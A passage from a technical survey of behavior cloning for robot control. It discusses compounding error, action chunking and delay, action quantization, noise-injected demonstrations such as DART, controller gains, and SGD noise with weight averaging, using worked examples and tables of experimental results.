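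$$\|x_{t+1}\|^2=\rho^2\|x_t\|^2+\|u_t\|^2+2\rho\|x_t\|\|u_t\|\cos\theta\ \ge\ (1-|\cos\theta|)\,\rho^2\|x_t\|^2 .$$

A lucky push requires $\cos\theta<-a$, which has probability at most $e^{-da^2/2}$. With $a=1-1/\rho$, the offset grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt\rho$ at every step without a lucky push, so it at least doubles when $\rho=4$. The limit on $H$ keeps the probability of any lucky push during the episode below one half.

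The rotation has to be new each time, because a policy with memory could learn a fixed one. In the final version, the dynamics stay the same over time, but the expert passes through a long series of separate places, each with its own rotation. A ball in $d$ dimensions has room for exponentially many such places. Giving each place its own rotation is also the least realistic part of the construction, because nothing the learner discovers in one place helps in the next. A real machine obeys much the same physics from one second to the next, so a policy with memory could often adapt, as the one that computes $\xi\rho$ does. The theorem proves that ordinary demonstrations cannot be sufficient for all unstable systems, but not that they are insufficient for a typical one.

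### Committing to several actions

For stable systems, action chunking is a more practical way to escape the exponential gap. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before the next observation. Nearly all large robot policies now use action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that it prevents exponential error growth when the dynamics are exponentially incrementally stable.

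The two cars from the earlier example show how. Suppose a learner copies the ordinary car's expert, who steers by $-0.4x$, but is in the reversed car, $x_{h+1}=0.9x_h-u_h$. The offset grows by 30% per step if it looks every time. Now let it plan $\ell$ actions at once, imagining that it is in the ordinary car. It expects its offset to halve at each step, so starting from $x$ it plans the actions $-0.4x,\,-0.2x,\,-0.1x$ and so on. In the reversed car, the offset at the end of the chunk is

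$$\big(2\cdot0.9^{\ell}-0.5^{\ell}\big)\,x .$$

The factor is 1.3 for $\ell=1$ but 0.95 for $\ell=7$ and 0.70 for $\ell=10$. The learner still steers the wrong way, but the planned corrections soon die out, and the road's slope towards the middle then reduces the offset. A constant bias of 0.0001 took the offset past 1 within 31 steps when the learner looked at every step. With the same bias and chunks of ten actions, the offset at the start of each chunk settles at about 0.002.

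The general argument is similar. Let $\rho$ again be the stability constant, which is below 1. Suppose that the learner plans by simulating its policy on a model of the dynamics, that the policy and the model are jointly stable, and that the policy's slope is at most $L_\pi$. If two runs begin a chunk a distance $\delta$ apart, their $i$-th planned actions differ by at most $L_\pi C\rho^{i-1}\delta$. The true dynamics are stable on their own, so after $\ell$ actions the two states differ by at most

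$$\big(C\rho^{\ell}+L_\pi C^2\,\ell\,\rho^{\ell-1}\big)\,\delta .$$

The exponential decay eventually outweighs the factor $\ell$, so a long enough chunk reduces every disturbance. For $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, this takes 26 steps. The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, as it was for the reversed car, provided the model is stable with the policy.

With such chunks, the summed squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's, capped at 1 per step, is at most a constant times the summed squared prediction error. The constant does not depend on the horizon. Because the theorem uses squared errors, it implies that evaluation risk, as defined earlier, is at most of order $\sqrt H$ times expert risk.

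This does not contradict the lower bound, because a chunked policy has a form of memory: most of its actions depend on a state it observed several steps earlier. A policy that predicts a long chunk but executes only the first action before observing the state again is memoryless, so the lower bound applies to it. Chunking also requires stable dynamics. In the unstable system $x_{h+1}=2x_h+u_h$, an error made at the start of a ten-step chunk is about 500 times larger by the end.

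The paper tests the idea on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. The policies saw the full state and learned from 100 demonstrations. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate, while the number of actions the policy predicted had only a small, temporary effect. This matches the theorem, in which only the number of actions carried out matters.

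### Delay and random delay

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, from August 2026, disputes this explanation. It compares chunked policies with delayed ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from $k$ steps earlier. Delayed policies never commit to a sequence of actions, so if they perform as well as chunked policies, commitment cannot explain chunking's benefit.

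The theory assumes deterministic dynamics in which the next state moves by at most $\delta$ when the state or action moves by $\delta$, and policies that are equally smooth. A learner that is $d$ away from the expert's state then carries that distance forward and adds an action error of up to $d+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the prediction error at a step. The distance can therefore double at every step, hence the growth of order $2^H\varepsilon$ for a memoryless policy. With chunks of $k$ actions, all of them depend on the same starting state, so the distance grows only from $d$ to about $(k+1)d$ over the whole chunk. The resulting bound is of order

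$$(k+1)^{H/k}\,\varepsilon ,$$

and the same bound holds for a policy with a delay of $k$ steps.

For $H=100$, $2^H$ is about $10^{30}$, while $(k+1)^{H/k}$ is about 26 billion for $k=10$ and 2,601 for $k=50$. This factor is still exponential in $H$ for any fixed $k$, and becomes polynomial only if the chunk length grows in proportion to the episode length. The paper shows that chunked policies cannot do better in general under these assumptions.

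The horizon-free guarantee of 2025 assumes exponential stability, under which the effect of an old error dies out. The 2026 theorem makes a weaker assumption, which only prevents the system from amplifying the error. The two theorems are therefore compatible, but the 2025 theorem does not show that chunking is better than delay. In the reversed car, a delayed learner that copies the ordinary expert steers by $-0.4\cdot0.5^k$ times the offset it saw $k$ steps ago. A delay of three steps is enough to make offsets shrink, by about 4% per step. Old information helps because the expert would have corrected most of the offset by now, so the learner steers less.

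The paper's experiments used diffusion policies trained on human demonstrations from two simulated benchmarks, Libero and Robomimic. The table gives success rates in percent for the best delay and the best chunk length.

| Tasks | Memoryless | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
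| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay recovers essentially all of the benefit of chunking on Libero, but only half of it on Tool Hang. A policy that picks a new delay at random for every action (last column) recovers nearly all of the rest.

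The paper attributes the gap to "implicit ensembling". A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations, and using all of these predictions works like pooling several models whose errors partly cancel. If so, averaging the predictions should work at least as well as choosing among them at random. Averaging did reduce prediction error across the Robomimic tasks, but it succeeded only 42.2% of the time on Tool Hang, which counts against this explanation. The random-delay result is solid evidence that a robot doesn't need to commit to a sequence of actions, but it is less clear why random delay works.

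### The expert's memory

Human demonstrators' actions depend on more than the current state, which the theorems do not account for. In one Libero task, people reached for a drawer handle and paused for several steps before pulling. Nothing visible changes during the pause, so a memoryless policy cannot tell whether to keep waiting or start pulling, but a policy that uses an observation from before the pause can. Across Libero-90, the best predictor of a person's action was the observation from ten steps earlier.

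Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that this is the main reason chunking helps. They trained diffusion policies that receive only the two most recent camera frames and always predict 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before its next observation. Across four simulated tasks, they compared demonstrations from experts that rely on memory with those from experts that do not. With memoryless experts, success was highest when the robot observed at every step, and fell almost steadily as it carried out more actions between observations.

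Zeng and colleagues also tested compounding error directly, on a task in which a robot screws a leg onto a table. Measures to reduce this error, including a variant of DAgger, changed the best number of blind actions (those executed without a new observation) much less than changing the type of expert did. When the policy had a long enough history of observations, blind execution stopped helping, and the policies that received new observations most often did best.

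This conflicts with the 2025 Tool Hang result, where chunking helped even though the expert was deterministic and memoryless. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The earlier policies may have had too little training data, which made compounding error worse. Or, because the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, discarding its failures may have made the remaining demonstrations depend on the past. The second explanation seems unlikely, because a deterministic, memoryless expert takes the same action in a given state whether or not the episode later fails. Discarding episodes therefore cannot change how its actions depend on the state.

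The amount of data is a more plausible explanation. The earlier policies learned from 100 demonstrations, and those of Zeng and colleagues from at least 200. More data makes the initial error smaller, so there is less error to compound. But if the error falls like $n^{-1/2}$, doubling the data reduces it by only about 30%, so differences between the tasks probably matter too.

The two papers from August 2026 agree that human memory is part of the explanation, but disagree about how much. On Libero, the tasks where people relied most on the past were not the ones where chunking helped most. In several tasks, a memoryless policy predicted the demonstrations about as well as the alternatives but succeeded much less often, which suggests compounding error. The papers also recommend different remedies. Zeng and colleagues favor policies that see a long history, while the Libero study reports that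 such policies usually perform very poorly and attributes this to the difficulty of learning from long histories with little data. Libero has only 50 demonstrations per task, so both papers could be right about their own settings.

None of this applies to the lower bounds. Those bounds use deterministic, memoryless experts, and the learner's difficulty comes entirely from its own errors. The closest practical tests are therefore those with memoryless experts. In these tests, chunking improved performance on Tool Hang but reduced it on the four tasks of Zeng and colleagues.

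### Rounded actions

Some robot policies are built like language models and predict actions as discrete tokens. This requires quantization, which rounds each continuous action to one of a finite set. The 2024 log-loss guarantees apply to predicting the rounded actions because they are discrete.

But the robot carries out the rounded actions, while the recorded states came from the exact ones. More demonstrations do not remove this mismatch. If a steering range from $-1$ to $1$ has 256 equal bins, the rounding error can be 0.004. If that error grows by 30% per step, as in the reversed car, it reaches 1 after 22 steps.

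*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (March 2026) gives a bound with a factor of $H$ instead of exponential growth by limiting how much the policy can change between nearby states. When the state moves by $\delta$, the action distribution may change by at most $\lambda\delta$ in total variation, for some constant $\lambda$.

This breaks the feedback loop. Suppose the learner's actions on the expert's states are off by about $e$, and let $G$ be the expert system's limit on how much it amplifies a disturbance. As long as the learner acts as it would have on the expert's states, it stays within $Ge$ of them. At the next step, the condition allows one to pair the two choices so that the learner takes exactly the same action as it would there, except with probability $\lambda Ge$. Over $H$ steps the chance of any departure is at most $\lambda GeH$, and a departure costs at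 most $H$. The expected loss from departures is therefore at most

$$\lambda G\cdot H\cdot(He),$$

which is a constant times $H$ times the summed prediction error $He$. An ordinary smooth policy has no such protection, because a small drift changes its action slightly every time, and the change feeds back into the next state.

Rounding does not make this condition easier to meet, even if the policy chooses at random between neighbouring bins to smooth the jump in the action at the edge of a bin. With bins of width $w$ and a policy of slope $L$, this random rounding makes $\lambda$ about $L/w$ and the rounding error about $w$, so finer bins do not improve the bound, just as less Gaussian noise does not. The bound becomes informative when the expert already randomizes smoothly on a scale much coarser than the bins.

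The choice of bins also matters. Some systems learn their representative actions from data instead of spacing them evenly. The paper shows that a learned set can have a small rounding error on the demonstrations and still violate the smoothness condition, which can lead to a large evaluation risk. Evenly spaced bins behave better because they limit the rounding error for all actions, including those that never occur in the demonstrations. The paper also proposes a version that uses a model of the dynamics, which does not need the smoothness condition and has a better dependence on the horizon.

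## Which demonstrations, controllers and training choices keep the risks close, 2017 to 2026

Better demonstrations can also close the exponential gap, even for a simple policy. The lower bound relies on demonstrations that never show how the expert corrects an offset in the first coordinate. Theorem 5 of Simchowitz and colleagues shows that plain behavior cloning is enough when the expert's states are instead spread smoothly around its path.

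### Well-spread states

The condition is that the expert's state at each step after the first has what Simchowitz and colleagues call a well-spread distribution. Such a distribution has a density $p$ and a bounded, convex region in which $\log p$ changes by at most $\Lambda\delta$ when the state moves by $\delta$. The probability that a state lies outside this region, or within $r_0$ of its edge, is at most $q$. Inside the region, a shift of size $\sigma$ changes the density by at most a factor of $e^{\Lambda\sigma}$, so the demonstrations contain states slightly off any given path almost as often as states on it.

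Suppose also that the expert makes the system exponentially incrementally stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and that the expert's and learner's policies are deterministic, bounded and smooth. The dynamics may be unstable on their own. If the expert risk is small enough, then

$$R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ c\,H\,d^2\,\frac{C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\Big(R_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi)+\sqrt q\Big),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the state and $c$ depends on the size, slope and curvature of the two policies. The term $\sqrt q$ pays for the states that the demonstrations cover poorly.

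The proof concerns the probability that the learner leaves a tube of radius $\sigma$ around the expert's path. Here $\kappa$ is the expert risk, and we ignore $q$.

1. Because the density changes slowly, the learner's average squared error at randomly shifted states is at most a constant times $\kappa^2$, provided that $\sigma\le1/\Lambda$.
2. Because the policies are smooth, the largest squared error anywhere within $\sigma$ of a state is at most of order $d(\kappa^2+\beta^2\sigma^4)$, where $\beta$ bounds their curvature. The factor $d$ appears because a random shift only partly points in the worst direction.
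3. If the largest error in the tube is at most $(1-\rho)\sigma/C$, the expert's stability keeps the learner inside. This is the feedback argument behind TaSIL.
4. By Markov's inequality, this condition fails with probability of order $dC^2(\kappa^2+\beta^2\sigma^4)/\big((1-\rho)^2\sigma^2\big)$. Choosing $\sigma^2=\kappa$ makes this proportional to $\kappa$, and a failure costs at most $H$.

This argument gives only one factor of $d$, so the stated $d^2$ is larger than necessary. However, the published proof applies the argument's fourth step to the worst of $H$ time steps as if it were a single time step. Adding up the probabilities can introduce another factor of $H$, but the bound remains polynomial.

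The conditions are strict, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the states follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, and the region extends seven standard deviations to each side. Then $\Lambda=70$, and with $r_0=0.1$ the term $\sqrt q$ is about 0.00004. The tube must be narrower than $1/\Lambda$, so the expert risk must be below $1/\Lambda^2$, or about 0.0002. A region of four standard deviations relaxes this limit to 0.0006 but increases $\sqrt q$ to 0.05, which is too large to be useful once multiplied by $H$.

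A good expert also shrinks the spread of the states. When the dynamics and the expert are both deterministic, all variation comes from the starting states, and a driver who halves every offset at each step reduces a standard deviation of 0.1 to about 0.0001 in ten steps. $\Lambda$ is then a thousand times larger, and the expert risk would have to be below about $2\times10^{-10}$. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that it should be enough for the states to be well-spread when pooled over all steps, or for the learner to see the expert's correct actions at states drawn from a wider distribution, but leave the proofs to future work.

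### Why density blocks the construction

In the pair of systems with $\mu=\tfrac12$, expert 1 responds to an offset $x$ in the first coordinate with $-1.5x$ and expert 2 with $0.875x$. The best hedge, $-0.3125x$, differs from each by $1.1875x$. If the first coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the demonstrations, the hedge's root-mean-square error is about 0.012 at every step where such offsets occur, compared with zero for the original demonstrations.

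A learner that fits the data well must now also distinguish between the systems. If its error is 0.001 per step, its response must be within 0.1 of the true expert's, and an offset in the first coordinate then shrinks at least tenfold per step. The same applies to the unstable systems, where the original demonstrations kept the expert's state at exactly zero.

Validation loss is a reasonable guide under these conditions, because a policy that would be dangerous slightly off the path already makes visible errors on held-out demonstrations. Without this spread in the demonstrations, the loss contains no information about errors off the path, so an engineer has to check how the demonstrations vary before trusting it.

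### Disturbing the expert on purpose

Disturbing the expert can create the missing variation. While the expert performs the task, software adds noise to each action before the robot carries it out, but records the action the expert intended. The robot drifts off course, the expert corrects it, and the recordings include the correction. In the discrete problems of 2021, an expert's ability to recover did not help an offline learner because the demonstrations never showed it. Noise injection adds recoveries to the demonstrations without requiring live queries to the expert.

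Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, turned this idea into an algorithm (the name stands for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories). The noise should resemble the mistakes the trained robot will make, but nobody knows these until the robot has been trained. DART approaches them in rounds:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations under an initial level of noise.
2. The learner fits a policy to all demonstrations so far and compares its actions with the expert's on the recorded states.
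3. The next round's noise has the same covariance as these differences, rescaled so that its expected total squared size over an episode equals $\alpha$, a guess at the final policy's error.

If the policy's errors are three times as large in steering as in braking, the noise is too. With $\alpha=0.5$ and 50 steps, the noise has a variance of 0.01 per step.

To justify their algorithm, Laskey and colleagues bound the difference between the learner's error on the noisy demonstrations and on its own states by $H\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of trajectories. Adding noise to the expert's actions is meant to reduce $D$. But for a deterministic robot with continuous actions, $D$ is infinite because Gaussian noise gives any single action probability zero, so the bound motivates the algorithm but guarantees little in this case.

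DART, which adds noise to the expert's actions during data collection, performed about as well as DAgger on simulated walking robots. On the humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger had to run earned 80% less than the expert. DART also needed as little as a third of the computation. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART's policies did 62% better on average than behavior cloning. The analysis assumes that the noise does not change how the expert behaves, which may not hold for people.

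### How much noise, and what to record

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that noise of a fixed size $\sigma$, equal in all directions, is enough if the expert can stabilize the system. The noise does not have to be adapted to the learner, as it is in DART. The expert has to provide the data only once, with noise in half of the demonstrations.

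The theorem assumes deterministic, smooth dynamics, smooth policies, and an expert that makes the system exponentially incrementally stable. As in Theorem 5, the system may be unstable without the expert. If $\sigma$ is below a limit set by the smoothness and stability constants, the summed squared distance between the learner's and expert's runs, capped at 1 per step, is at most of order

$$\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\big(\text{summed squared prediction error on the mixture}\big).$$

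This implies that the evaluation risk is at most of order $H/\sigma$ times the learner's prediction error, which is summed over steps as in expert risk but measured on the mixture. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem for unstable systems, which applies only to undisturbed demonstrations.

The two cars show why a little noise helps so much. Each expert halves every offset. If random pushes of up to 0.05 disturb the car at every step, it is typically about 0.03 from the centre and never more than 0.1. At an offset of 0.03, the ordinary car's expert steers by $-0.012$ and the reversed car's expert by $+0.012$. A policy that steers the wrong way therefore has an error of about 0.027 per step on these demonstrations, compared with zero on demonstrations without noise.

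Theorem 5 requires spread in every direction, but noise in the actions may not move the state in every direction. It doesn't have to, because the learner's mistakes are also errors in its actions, so to a first approximation they can push the state only in directions where the noise also pushes it. The directions that the system amplifies most also receive the most data. Smoothness limits the effect of the smaller errors in other directions.

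Half of the data is clean because noisy episodes may almost never pass through the expert's undisturbed path. The paper constructs two policies with curvature $C_\pi$ that differ by about $C_\pi\sigma^2$ near that path and agree further out. A single clean demonstration is enough to distinguish them. When actions have many dimensions, a learner with only noisy demonstrations almost certainly has a summed squared error of at least order $C_\pi^2\sigma^4$. An analysis without clean data therefore has to balance this error against the benefit of noise, which leads to a very small recommended $\sigma$. With both clean and noisy data, $\sigma$ can be as large as the smoothness limit allows.

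A finer version of the bound shows when more noisy data stops helping. If very large prediction errors are rare enough, the summed squared distance is at most of order

$$E_{\text{clean}}+\frac{H}{\sigma^4}E_{\text{mix}}^2 ,$$

where $E_{\text{clean}}$ and $E_{\text{mix}}$ are the summed squared prediction errors on the clean demonstrations and the mixture. Take $H=100$ and $\sigma=0.5$, ignore constants, and suppose the two errors are equal. The second term is then 0.16 when they are 0.01, but only 0.000016 when they are 0.0001. From there on, the horizon hardly matters.

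The experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motors, agree with much of this. Larger noise improved performance up to a point. At $\sigma=1$, which shifts each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, behavior cloning still improved if the recordings contained the intended actions, but failed badly if they contained the noisy ones. At $\sigma=0.5$, the share of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. One-shot noise injection roughly matched DAgger and DART on this robot and was more reliable than either on the humanoid. Action chunking failed on HalfCheetah, as expected for a system that is unstable without feedback.

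These experts were trained networks, whose intended actions are easy to record. Human demonstrators get tired, and when they guide a robot's arm by hand, only the executed motion is recorded. Random pushes may also be unacceptable in delicate tasks, a limitation noted in the paper, and contact with objects breaks the smoothness assumption.

Noisy demonstrations also make a better validation set. In the car example, the right policy and the wrong-way policy have the same loss on a clean validation set but different losses on a noisy one. Loss is often higher on noisy demonstrations because the expert's corrections are harder to predict than its routine actions, so a fair comparison between policies uses the same validation set for each.

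### Controller gains

Between the policy and the motors of many robots sits a proportional-derivative controller. The policy requests a position $a$, and for a joint at position $y$ moving at speed $\dot y$, the controller applies the force

$$K_p(a-y)-K_d\,\dot y ,$$

plus a correction for gravity. The gain $K_p$ acts like the stiffness of a spring, and $K_d$ sets the damping. If the requests have independent errors of intensity $s^2$, Seo finds that the position error of a single joint settles at a variance of

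$$\frac{s^2K_p}{2K_d}.$$

The controller multiplies the errors by $K_p$ before they reach the joint, and damping removes the energy they add. This multiplication puts a factor of $K_p^2$ in the variance, but a stiffer spring allows less displacement for the same energy, which cancels one $K_p$. Soft, heavily damped controllers therefore suppress errors best.

Seo also bounds the probability that the joint ever strays further than $r$ from the expert's path. For one joint and $H$ steps, it is at most

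$$2(H+1)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r^2}{2\,\Gamma\,(\text{validation loss}+\text{slack})}\Big),$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the controller amplifies errors over the episode, and the slack covers the difference between validation error and error during the task. For a stable controller, $\Gamma$ stays bounded as episodes get longer. The gains thus change the ratio between the two kinds of error by a constant factor.

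Changing the gains also changes the validation loss, for a reason that has little to do with safety. To produce the same force on a resting joint, a controller half as stiff needs a target position twice as far from the current one. A 5% error in that distance causes the same force error with either controller, but the squared loss is four times as large with the softer one.

In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) ran the experiments that Seo's theory is meant to explain. They recorded simulated demonstrations as raw forces and converted them into position requests for each choice of controller gains, so the states stayed nearly the same and only the action labels changed. On all six tasks, policies with soft, heavily damped controllers succeeded significantly more often, although their validation loss was higher. When they replayed recorded actions with added noise about as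 large as the validation error, the soft controllers still mostly succeeded and the stiff ones failed completely.

Bronars and colleagues found the same ranking on a real robot arm, where they collected 100 new demonstrations for each of four settings. In a separate study with 12 operators, soft and heavily damped control did not make demonstrations harder to give, provided each operator could adjust the input device's sensitivity. Reinforcement learning, which trains on the states the learner reaches, succeeded at every combination of gains after retuning.

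Seo's own test used a simulated arm that picks up a can. The table gives averages over three training runs for each setting.

| Controller | Validation loss | Episodes that strayed too far |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, heavily damped | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, heavily damped | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, lightly damped | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, lightly damped | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The setting with the lowest validation loss did by far the worst. However, the threshold for straying, a combined joint error of 4.6, was loose. Even in the safest setting, the error peaked at 2.75 on average, so these rates do not measure success on the task.

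Multiplying the loss by the variance formula still puts the last two settings in the wrong order. From top to bottom, $K_p/K_d$ grows in the proportions 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the products are 0.68, 0.76, 2.9 and 2.2. Seo gets the right order by giving the running policy a small push, measuring the largest deviation that follows, and multiplying its square by the prediction error near the states reached. That product is about 900 times larger for the worst setting than for the best. The formula describes only the controller, so much of the difference probably comes from how the policy reacts to the push.

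One can therefore use validation loss to compare policies under the same controller, but not to choose the controller. The push test can help with that choice, but it requires running the policy.

### Noise from the optimizer

Even with the data and the controller fixed, validation loss may not distinguish good policies from bad ones. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned an expert for the Walker2d task under favorable conditions. The expert and the dynamics were deterministic, the learner's network could represent the expert, and there were 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward fluctuated sharply, even between consecutive updates of the network.

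Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of data. To test the effect of these random updates, the team took a policy with a good reward and moved its weights by small amounts along two of the update directions. The validation loss changed almost linearly, while the reward jumped up and down with no visible pattern.

For example, suppose the right policy multiplies an offset by 0.98 at each step, and noise in the last update changes this factor to 0.94 or 1.02. At an offset of 0.01, the two resulting policies choose actions that differ by only 0.0008, which hardly affects the loss. But an offset of 0.0001 shrinks toward zero with a factor of 0.94 and exceeds 1 after 466 steps with a factor of 1.02.

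The swings persisted even when every update used new demonstrations, so Block and colleagues attribute them to the optimizer rather than to a lack of data. Larger networks, standard regularization and transformers given the last 32 states and actions did not help either. Much larger batches and rapidly shrinking update steps did reduce the swings, but they made training slower or required more computation.

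The cheapest effective remedy was to average the weights over the course of training. After each update, the learner also updates a running average,

$$\bar\theta_t=\gamma\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_t ,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the current weights and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and it uses the policy with weights $\bar\theta$. This greatly reduced the swings across simulated robots and network designs, with essentially no drawbacks. In preliminary experiments with language models, averaging also made it less necessary to shrink the update steps towards the end of training.

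In the calculation above, averaging the factors 0.94 and 1.02 restores 0.98. Averaging works here because the noise scatters the policy around a stable one. It would probably not help in the lower-bound simulations of 2025, where the noise is centred on an unstable policy.

When several checkpoints have nearly the same validation loss, choosing the one with the lowest loss is close to choosing at random. The estimated Hellinger distance tracked reward in the 2024 Walker2d experiment, but it can replace test runs only if the policy assigns probabilities to actions.
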